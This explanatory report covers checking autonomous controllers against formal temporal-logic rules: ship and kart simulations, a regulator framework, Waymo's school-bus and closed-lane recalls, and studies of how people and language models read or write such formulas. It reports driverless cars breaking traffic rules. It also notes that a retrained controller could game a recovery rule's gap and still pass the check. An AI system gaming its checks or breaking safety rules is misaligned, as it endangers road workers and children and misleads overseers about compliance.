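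A ship that never meets another ship obeys these rules without doing anything, just as a car that never leaves the track obeys the recovery rule. In both cases the "if" part of the rule never comes true, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

Vacuous runs can hide bad behaviour. In random scenarios, 79 per cent of runs with an ordinarily trained ship included no encounter, so even a ship that broke the rules in every encounter would have complied in 79 per cent of its runs. Müller and colleagues report compliance with and without the vacuous runs, and base their main comparison on the results without them. The table gives percentages, with ranges for the three search methods they tried.

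| Measure | Random scenarios, ordinary training | Random scenarios, training on failures | Searched scenarios, ordinary training | Searched scenarios, training on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an encounter | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
| Compliance in all runs | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 | 57.6 | 86.7–86.8 |
| Compliance in runs with an encounter | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |

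Training on failures taught the ships to handle encounters better. In random scenarios, however, they also got into more encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. A ship's steering affects whether an encounter occurs, so leaving out the vacuous runs, which have no encounter, means comparing the ships on different sets of situations. The figure for all runs measures how often a voyage involves a violation.

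The improvement was much larger in the searched scenarios. These came from the pools used for training on failures, which may have given the ships trained on failures an advantage. But with ten repetitions for each of three search methods, only about one test scenario in thirty came from any one ship's own training, so memorisation can explain little of the difference. Müller and colleagues had also tuned the training settings for the ordinary ships, which favoured the ordinary ships.

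The ships trained on failures complied better, but in random scenarios they reached their destination in only about 45 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for the others. The reward was still a weighted sum, with a fixed penalty for each violation and a bonus for arriving. Müller and colleagues dropped the outer "always" from the formula for the reward so that the penalty could come 210 seconds after an encounter began instead of at the end of a 20-minute run.

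### Why a check is still needed

A training score is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and the controller's weights keep changing during those runs. Yang and colleagues showed that for rules with an open-ended "always" or "eventually", no fixed amount of experience is enough in every environment. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control test, fine-tuning on robustness values did not eliminate crashes at any checkpoint.

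The results for reward machines on the simpler rule are the strongest evidence against the need to check controllers after training. If such controllers completed millions of runs without a violation, under conditions as varied as those in real use, developers would have less reason to attempt a proof for each one. But the satisfaction rates themselves come from a check after training, since Bozkurt and colleagues measured them in separate test episodes using the ordinary definition of the formula.

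Their theorem would further weaken the case for a later check if someone could show that a particular controller reaches a total of 1. This would mean showing that every step of almost every run earns the full reward, which is about as hard as verifying the formula directly. The ship results would also weaken the case if compliance in encounters came close to 100 per cent in scenarios found by a search that played no part in training. Compliance is now about 72 per cent in scenarios like those the ships trained on, and Müller and colleagues recommend a separate safeguard for any ship that must always comply.

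## Outside checks of a robot policy and of driverless cars

The researchers who trained the ship controllers could search their own simulator for failures, but a regulator that has to approve someone else's machine may have only recordings of what it did. Sakano and colleagues designed ROVER for this situation. With ROVER, the regulator checks the recordings against STL rules and tells the developers which behaviour to improve.

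### What the regulator reports

The regulator writes the rules, collects runs of a finished controller and computes each run's robustness value for each rule. The designers then adjust the reward and train the controller further. The paper names no outside agency, so the researchers seem to have acted as both regulator and designers.

Besides the pass rate, the regulator reports three numbers for each rule:

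- The total robustness value (TRV) is the sum of the values over all runs, although the paper's tables give the average.
- The largest robustness value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest value of any run, so it shows the worst violation.
- The average violation robustness value (AVRV) is the average over the runs that break the rule.

If five runs have values of 12, 8, 5, −1 and −9, the average is 3, the worst violation is −9 and the average violation is −5.

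The regulator bases its recommendation on these three numbers. If all three are strongly negative, it asks for a better policy. If the worst violation is far below the average violation, it asks the designers to study unusual cases, because a few runs may be failing badly. This comparison can't detect a single bad failure, because when only one run breaks the rule, the worst and average violations are the same.

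The regulator also combines the robustness values into a safety score, a weighted sum over all the rules. Values for different rules have no common scale, so the weights must convert between units as well as reflect each rule's importance. The paper reports neither the weights nor the scores.

### Before and after retraining

The first test used the racing game Mario Kart. The original reward depended on progress round the track, whether the kart kept moving and stayed on the road, and lap time. The second test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random goals without hitting obstacles. It moved forward at a constant speed, read 24 LiDAR distances and chose among five turning rates.

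In the game, the kart had to keep to a speed limit of 90, return to the track within 60 steps, and, once it started a sharp turn, not accelerate until it had almost straightened out. The robot had to follow any sharp turn with a gentle stretch within 50 steps, reach its goal within 800 steps, and move away within 50 steps whenever it came closer than 0.5 metres to an obstacle. Each entry gives the figure before and after retraining.

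| Rule | Runs that pass (%) | Average value | Worst violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: speed limit | 30 → 83 | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
| Game: return to track | 8 → 99 | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Game: wait to accelerate | 87 → 95 | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9 → 36 | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
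| Robot: goal in time | 18 → 54 | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| Robot: leave obstacles | 45 → 67 | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

The pass rate rose for every rule, by 39.5 percentage points on average. Sakano and colleagues report an average of 43.8. The difference comes from the robot's turning rule, whose pass rate rose by 27 points, from 9 to 36 per cent. The caption of its table gives the gain as 53, which is the gain for the game's speed limit. Replacing 27 with 53 raises the average to 43.8.

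The abstract also reports a 27 per cent improvement in smooth driving from tests on a real robot, but that figure comes from simulation. For the real robot, the paper shows hand-drawn paths and gives no pass rates. The test area was a quarter the size of the simulated one, and the robot drove at half speed. Both controllers reached the goal, and the retrained one took a smoother path, though with more turns than in simulation.

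On the track rule, the pass rate rose from 8 to 99 per cent after retraining, but the worst violation stayed at −19. The average violation before retraining was also −19, so all 92 failing runs must have had exactly that value. The overall averages fit if every passing run scored 1, since 0.08 × 1 − 0.92 × 19 = −17.4. The game probably stores the type of surface as a code number, which the robustness value then reflects. A kart that returned to the track one step late would then score the same as one that never returned, so the unchanged worst violation doesn't mean that the one remaining failure was as serious as the earlier ones.

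The average value for the speed limit hid frequent violations. Before retraining it was −0.13, which is "marginal" on the paper's scale, but 70 per cent of runs broke the limit, by 11.45 on average. The other runs must have stayed about 26 below the limit to bring the average so close to zero.

### Training on the rules that score the result

To improve the kart, the designers raised the penalties for speeding and for long periods off the track, and dropped the lap-time term, which had rewarded fast driving. For the robot, they penalised abrupt changes in turning and raised the penalty for being close to obstacles. The regulator then measured the new controllers with the same rules.

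Higher pass rates on those rules show that the designers could act on the regulator's findings, but they are weaker evidence that the driving improved in ways the rules don't cover. For example, the penalty for long absences could teach the kart to exploit the gap in the recovery rule by touching the track only once every 60 steps, and the reported pass rate would not reveal this. Driving slowly also makes the speed limit easy to obey, and the paper gives no lap times or completion rates for the game.

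Developers need to know what the law requires, so keeping the rules secret would not be sensible, and Sakano and colleagues recommend that designers see the specifications during training. A regulator could instead keep the test conditions secret, or add a few rules that were not used in retraining. All the reported game runs took place on one track with nothing else in the way. Using a second track, or adding a rule that the kart must stay on the road for some time after returning, would have better tested whether the improvement was general.

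The experiment also did not control for extra training. The original robot had trained for only 500 episodes, and Sakano and colleagues call it under-trained. The retrained robot trained for a few hundred more. Its largest gain was in reaching the goal on time, although neither change to the reward concerned time. Straighter paths may have helped, but longer training with the old reward might have produced much of the same gain. Training another copy for the same number of episodes with the old reward would have separated the two effects, and repeating both versions several times would have shown how much results vary between training runs.

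One hundred runs are enough to show that the jump from 8 to 99 per cent was not due to chance. They are less convincing for the acceleration rule, because if retraining had made no difference, two sets of 100 runs with this many failures would still differ by 8 points or more about one time in twelve. A single failure in 100 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Sakano and colleagues say that ROVER does not address rare events or how well the sampled runs cover the possible situations.

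### Crash rates on public roads

ROVER's regulator could read the kart's speed and the surface it was driving on directly from the game, and could run the game as often as necessary. Regulators of driverless taxis have to rely on reported crashes, complaints and what the company tells them.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82 per cent lower. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 per cent lower.

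Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and other researchers can download the data. One adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human crash rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, although in Austin the driverless cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

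The comparison is limited as a way to judge whether the cars follow particular rules. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures because its cars have driven too few miles there. It pools all software releases, so a fault in one release may hardly show. It has too little data to assess deaths separately. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes, which slightly lowers the average crash rate.

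### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped when they approach a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account of the Waymo incidents. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles sometimes broke this kind of rule.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires and publishes, Waymo explains that its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The software had a feature to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior.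 After that, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

So a change to one part of the software made a previously harmless feature in another part cause violations. Waymo says it evaluates every new release before using it on the road, so its evaluation presumably missed the problem. The company's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and passed a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

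Outside observers found more cases. According to Good Morning America, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the school district counted at least 19 from August onwards. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these came after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the correction, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials pointed to at least three violations after the installation was complete. Either the correction was incomplete or the cars in these later cases passed the buses for a different reason.

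The federal investigation began with a media report of a single incident. NHTSA reasoned that other cases were likely because the cars were driving about two million miles a week. In December, the agency sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to help find similar incidents and establish how widespread the problem was.

### A school-bus rule in STL

Let S be true whenever a stopped bus on the car's road has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Let g be the distance in metres from the front of the car to the bus, positive before the car reaches the bus and negative afterwards. A rule against passing the bus is then

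always( (S and g > 0) → ( g > 0 until[0,600] not S ) )

Whenever the car approaches a signalling bus, it must stay behind the bus until the signals go off. The time window is based on the assumption that they go off within 600 seconds. Suppose g is 20, 9, 4 and −3 at four successive readings, and the signals go off only at the fifth. The negative value at the fourth reading means the car passed the bus while the bus was still signalling, so the car broke the rule, as the car in the September case did.

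Unlike the Texas law, the formula lets a car creep towards the bus as long as the car stays behind it. Requiring a complete stop would take another condition on the car's speed. The formula is also too strict for a car that is 3 metres away at full speed when the lights come on. Whoever writes the rule has to settle such cases, and readers can easily misunderstand the choice. The robustness value would be as hard to interpret as the one for the kart's track rule. S is either true or false, so any margin assigned to it is arbitrary and only the verdict is meaningful.

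To check the rule from outside, an observer needs synchronized records of whether the bus is signalling, where the car is relative to the bus, and whether the software is driving. A camera on the bus can record the first two, and an empty driver's seat shows that the software is driving. The observer does not need access to the software, and one clear recording is enough to prove a violation.

Estimating how often the cars break the rule is harder, because the observer must also count the times they obeyed it. Austin's 19 violations would mean a failure rate of nearly one in ten if the cars had 200 encounters with signalling buses, but about one in a thousand if they had 20,000. Total mileage can't replace this count, because most miles involve no stopped school bus and so don't test the rule, just as voyages in which the simulated ship never met another vessel didn't test how it behaved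 around one.

A rule is easier to check when the authority controls the event that triggers it. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a 2026 regulation that lets emergency officials electronically mark off an area, which driverless cars must then leave or avoid within two minutes. If the restriction lasts L seconds after that grace period, one can write this as

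always( request → always[120, 120+L] outside the area )

The official's own system records the time and boundary of the request, so the only other data needed are the cars' positions. The formula "eventually[0,120] outside the area" would be too weak, because a car could satisfy it by leaving briefly and driving back in.

### Closed freeway lanes

The rule "never drive in a lane closed for construction" is simpler and has no time window. Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly in 2026. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the spring. It also uses Wilkins's account of a second recall report in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and KQED's description of the California order in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

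| Date (2026) | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | freeway restrictions, then new software from 16 June; freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | software update on 6 November |
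| 9 November | 3, on US Route 101 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

After every correction, more cars entered closed lanes. The corrections may still have helped, since nobody has published how many closures the cars handled properly, and the causes may have differed. In April, cars drove past closure signs on the ramps. In May, they passed between cones, and according to NHTSA, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation resembles the trade-off in a reward function, where a gain elsewhere can outweigh a violation, but NHTSA doesn't say that the software was maximising a reward.

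California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get round police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other concerns closed lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

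None of the eleven autumn entries led to a collision or an injury, so none would appear in the crash comparison, even if it included freeways. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate implies about 1,023 injury crashes and the Waymo rate about 182. Adding eleven injury crashes to Waymo's total would lower the reduction only from 82 to 81 per cent. A low crash rate is therefore compatible with repeated violations of a rule that protects road workers.

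These violations don't refute the finding that the cars injure fewer people per mile. Human drivers also illegally pass school buses and enter closed lanes. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall report gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both human drivers and driverless cars.

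The recalls are also not direct evidence about controllers trained on a reward. The reports describe features that engineers designed, such as the one for priority vehicles, and software that predicts how others will behave, rather than a single trained network. It is not publicly known how much of the driving comes from learned components. In difficult situations, the software can also ask a person at a remote centre for information, so a recording may partly reflect human advice. This matters a great deal to someone looking for the cause of the car's behaviour, but little to someone checking a rule from outside, because the rule applies to what the car does.

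According to KQED, California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Part of the evidence could be a count of the closures its cars handle correctly. If the cars met 300 closures under realistic and varied conditions without entering any, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that they enter fewer than about 1 per cent of such closures. But the order also covers testing on the state's freeways, so Waymo would have to collect this evidence in other states, on closed tracks or in simulation. The regulator would then have to judge whether closures there are similar enough to those in California.

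## Whether people can read the specifications

A proof, a simulation test or a regulator's report is only as good as the rule it relies on. Someone has to judge whether that rule captures what people need, which is validation rather than verification. Advocates of formal specifications often argue that people can make this judgment because a formula, unlike a network's weights, has a definite meaning they can put into words. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can tell what a formula allows.

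### A formula that looks right

The first experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Participants saw a map and an STL formula, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game.

A small invented case shows why this is hard. A corridor has six squares, numbered 0 to 5. Squares 0 and 1 are blue's home, the flag is on square 5, and no red agent is near. Blue starts on square 0, moves at most one square per step and has 12 steps. The proposed formula is

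eventually[0,12](at the flag) and eventually[0,12](at home) and always[0,12](clear of red)

Each part of the formula matches one of the game's requirements, but a losing plan can satisfy the formula as well as a winning one. In one winning plan that satisfies it, blue walks to the flag, arrives at step 5 and is home again at step 9. If blue stays at the flag instead, it loses, but all three parts still hold. The first holds at step 5, the second holds at step 0 because blue started at home, and the third holds throughout.

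The formula doesn't require the visit home to come after the visit to the flag. Nesting one operator inside another fixes this:

eventually[0,6](at the flag and eventually[0,6](at home)) and always[0,12](clear of red)

A reader could compare the first formula with the list of requirements, or try it on a sensible plan, without noticing the mistake. To find it, the reader has to look for a plan that obeys the formula and still loses.

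### The first experiment

Most of the 62 participants had little or no background in formal methods, but Siu and colleagues classed 13 as familiar with the field. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They could answer that the formula was valid (every plan that satisfies it wins), that no plan could satisfy it, or that it permitted a plan that loses. Without the second answer, a formula that no plan can satisfy would count as valid, because no losing plan would satisfy it. Each case showed the formula in its raw form, as indented English or as a decision tree.

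Participants answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Half of the 60 formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole explanation. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, but the longest had only 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that each rule set would fit into one paragraph and that real systems need far longer rule sets.

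Participants also accepted formulas more often than not, both when the formulas were valid and when they permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a formula is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets dangerous rules through.

Earlier data give some support for the bias. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) asked students and researchers who already knew LTL whether a single given trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, as expected, since the participants were trained and the question was easier. But in one round of the 2022 study, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the trace violated the formula.

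Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who had it were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in confidence. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable to people. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

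### Asking readers for examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. The blue agent now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of 55 participants judged ten formulas as valid or invalid.

A control group gave only their answers. The other two groups had to support theirs by drawing runs on the map. They drew three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a run-time monitor rejected any run that broke the formula. Hurley and colleagues excluded four people who had talked through their reasoning aloud and eight who gave up, leaving 43 participants.

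| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their answers. The groups were small, and a rough calculation from the published means and spreads puts the effect of drawing runs with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. It also lasted only one session, while most of the evidence that such exercises help students comes from whole courses.

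In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs participants drew broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy. When the formula was invalid, these runs came with right answers more often than wrong ones. A losing run that breaks the formula is no evidence against it, so some participants seem to have reached the right answer for a wrong reason. Participants who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to draw runs that satisfied the formula. They had understood it well enough to produce winning examples, but had not found a run that satisfied it and still lost.

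One participant avoided this trap by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would let it.

The second experiment did not clearly reproduce the first experiment's bias towards accepting formulas, since a formula's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. The bias may depend on the task, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect it.

The averages of 45 per cent in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second are not directly comparable, because the first had three possible answers and the second had two. Random guessing would score 33 and 50 per cent on average. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second. These figures are not comparable either, because the experiments used different games, tutorials and formulas,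 and the second left out people who gave up. The second experiment's formulas were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols.

Both experiments used an unfamiliar game and mostly untrained people. An engineer who works with one machine for years would probably do better, but real rules are also longer, and real intentions are harder to define than the goal of winning a game. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real robot validation.

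### Letting machines do the reading

Some would reply that a formula is useful even if people misread it. A verification tool or a run-time monitor needs an exact rule, and its result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the symbols. Siu says in the MIT News interview that having a precise meaning is different from being readable, and that the experiment is no reason to abandon formal specifications.

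This is true, but it doesn't help if the formula is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a checker can then pass an unsafe plan, giving false assurance. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that when a planner works from a translated instruction, any claim of correctness is relative to that translation.

A better reply is that tools can find the losing plan. A model checker explores every run of a discrete model and, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, either confirms that all of them satisfy a rule or returns one that doesn't. An engineer could use it to search for a plan that satisfies the formula but does not win, and in the corridor it would find one almost immediately.

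To do this, the tool needs a second formula that defines winning. Such a definition exists for a game but not for a requirement like "drive considerately near cyclists". Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their winning conditions stood in for intentions that are much harder to write down. If two people can each write a formula for the same requirement, comparing the formulas is still worthwhile, because any run that satisfies only one of them reveals a mistake in at least one. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both people made.

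When there is no second formula, a tool can generate runs that the rule permits and ask a person whether they are acceptable, so the person does not have to read the formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing a varied set of runs with low robustness values, because these only just satisfy the rule.

In the corridor, low robustness values alone would not help. Let the margin for being at the flag be 0.5 minus the distance to square 5, and the margin for being at home be 1.5 minus the square's number. The winning plan and the losing plan, which stays at the flag, both reach a margin of 0.5 at the flag and 1.5 at home, so both have a robustness value of 0.5. The tool would have to vary the runs in some other way, for example by where they end.

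Siu and colleagues propose showing people several formulas and asking which one is valid, so that accepting the first one is no longer the easy answer. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than logic experts. Neither experiment tested these ideas.

### Translating plain language into formulas

People who struggle with formulas could state requirements in ordinary language and have a language model translate them. Siu and colleagues report that participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made many mistakes when translating English into LTL but did well when translating LTL into English, so help with writing formulas would be useful.

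The newest error rates are for LTL. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested two current models on three sets of sentences and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. For STL, which adds numbers and time windows, *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on a standard set called DeepSTL.

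| Sentences | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover (LTL) | Claude Opus 5.5: 97% | GPT-6 Astra: 96% |
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects (LTL) | Claude Opus 5.5: 91% | GPT-6 Astra: 88% |
| Nested rules of unfamiliar shapes (LTL) | Claude Opus 5.5: 74% | GPT-6 Astra: 73% |
| DeepSTL (STL) | Claude Opus 4.7: 66% | GPT-5.4: 52% |

The rover commands combine at most three requirements from eleven known families, which helps explain the high scores. The models got about a quarter of the nested rules wrong, and those rules are closer in structure to the recovery rule for a car that leaves the track than the rover commands are. Each LTL figure comes from a single run.

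The STL scores may understate the models' ability, because the test compares each answer with a reference formula and can reject a correct answer written in a different form. A harder set also requires unit conversions, such as "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres and "within half an hour" to a window of 1,800 seconds. On that set, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference for 26 per cent of the English sentences, but human judges accepted 53 per cent of a sample. Ye and colleagues trained a much smaller model to call a calculator for the conversions, and the judges accepted 53 per cent of its answers too.

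Even a low error rate adds up over a whole specification. If each of 20 rules has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 54 per cent. At 91 per cent per rule, the chance of getting all 20 right is 15 per cent.

Mistranslated formulas rarely look wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were well formed 94 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 28 per cent of the time, so a syntax check would have caught few of its errors.

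Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give a good example of a plausible mistake. They had six models from 2025 or earlier translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The models' first-try success rates ranged from 63 to 83 per cent. One requirement allowed an operator to override an automatic mode except under two special conditions, named EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer was

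always( (automatic mode and not EMCON and not HERO) → next(override permitted) )

This formula correctly permits the override in normal conditions. Under EMCON or HERO, however, its "if" part is false, which makes the whole formula true, so a system that allows the override still passes. The prohibition needs a separate rule stating that under EMCON or HERO there is no override. Only 17 per cent of the translations of this requirement were correct. Across all the requirements, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 errors in which a formula could be true even though the system broke the requirement.

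Some translation errors arise because the original sentence leaves out a number or can be read in two ways. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that prompts the user to clear up these problems before it translates the sentence into STL. The system matched the reference formula for 67 per cent of the sentences in DeepSTL and 71 per cent in a second set, compared with 53 and 57 per cent for the best earlier system. The ten people who answered its questions all had at least three years' experience with STL, so ordinary users might gain less.

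An example that Fang and colleagues use to explain the method contains an error of its own. After the clarification, the sentence requires one signal to fall by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when another signal first exceeds 0.2 at some point between seconds 10 and 150. The printed formula is

eventually[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → always[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, this formula restricts x₂ from second 0 to second 30 rather than from second 100 to second 130. It also replaces a fall of 0.5 with a limit of 0.5.

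In a second example, engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds", but the formula uses "eventually", so an engine that dips briefly to 2,650 rpm and then climbs to 3,200 would pass. *RESTL* (2025) lists the same confusion between "remains" and "eventually" as a typical error of a trained translation model. If specialists can publish formulas with such errors, a user who only reads the model's output is unlikely to catch them all.

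Asking the model for every possible reading can also reveal ambiguity. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences, and ChatGPT found all the expected readings for three of them. Its main mistake was starting a time window at the wrong moment.

### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

Specification mining derives a formula from recordings instead of from a sentence. According to *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), a mining tool looks for properties that all the recordings share, or that separate good examples from bad ones. Tumova and colleagues write that some methods learn a whole STL formula and others learn only its thresholds.

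Recordings usually fit many formulas. Suppose that in every good lap a car that left the track was back within 14 steps, and in every bad lap it took at least 40. Any limit from 14 to 39 steps separates the two groups, and nothing in the data supports the 60 steps that Sakano and colleagues' regulator allowed, or any other number outside that range. If the good drivers also happened to stay below 70, "speed always below 70" fits the good laps equally well, although it may describe only their habits. A dangerous situation that never came up in the recordings does not affect the formula.

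Someone has to read the mined formula and decide whether it is a requirement or a coincidence. Many claims that formulas are readable come from this field. Siu and colleagues quote a mined rule with conditions such as z staying below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. Each symbol in it has an exact meaning, but a reader can't easily tell from the formula alone why the limit is 1.69, or what a machine that obeyed the rule might do at time 492.

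Researchers have also done only limited tests of mining as a way to train controllers. Manganaris and colleagues found that most policies based on mined rules had been tried only in very simple environments, and that the latest work had reached two-dimensional navigation, simulated walking robots and driving.
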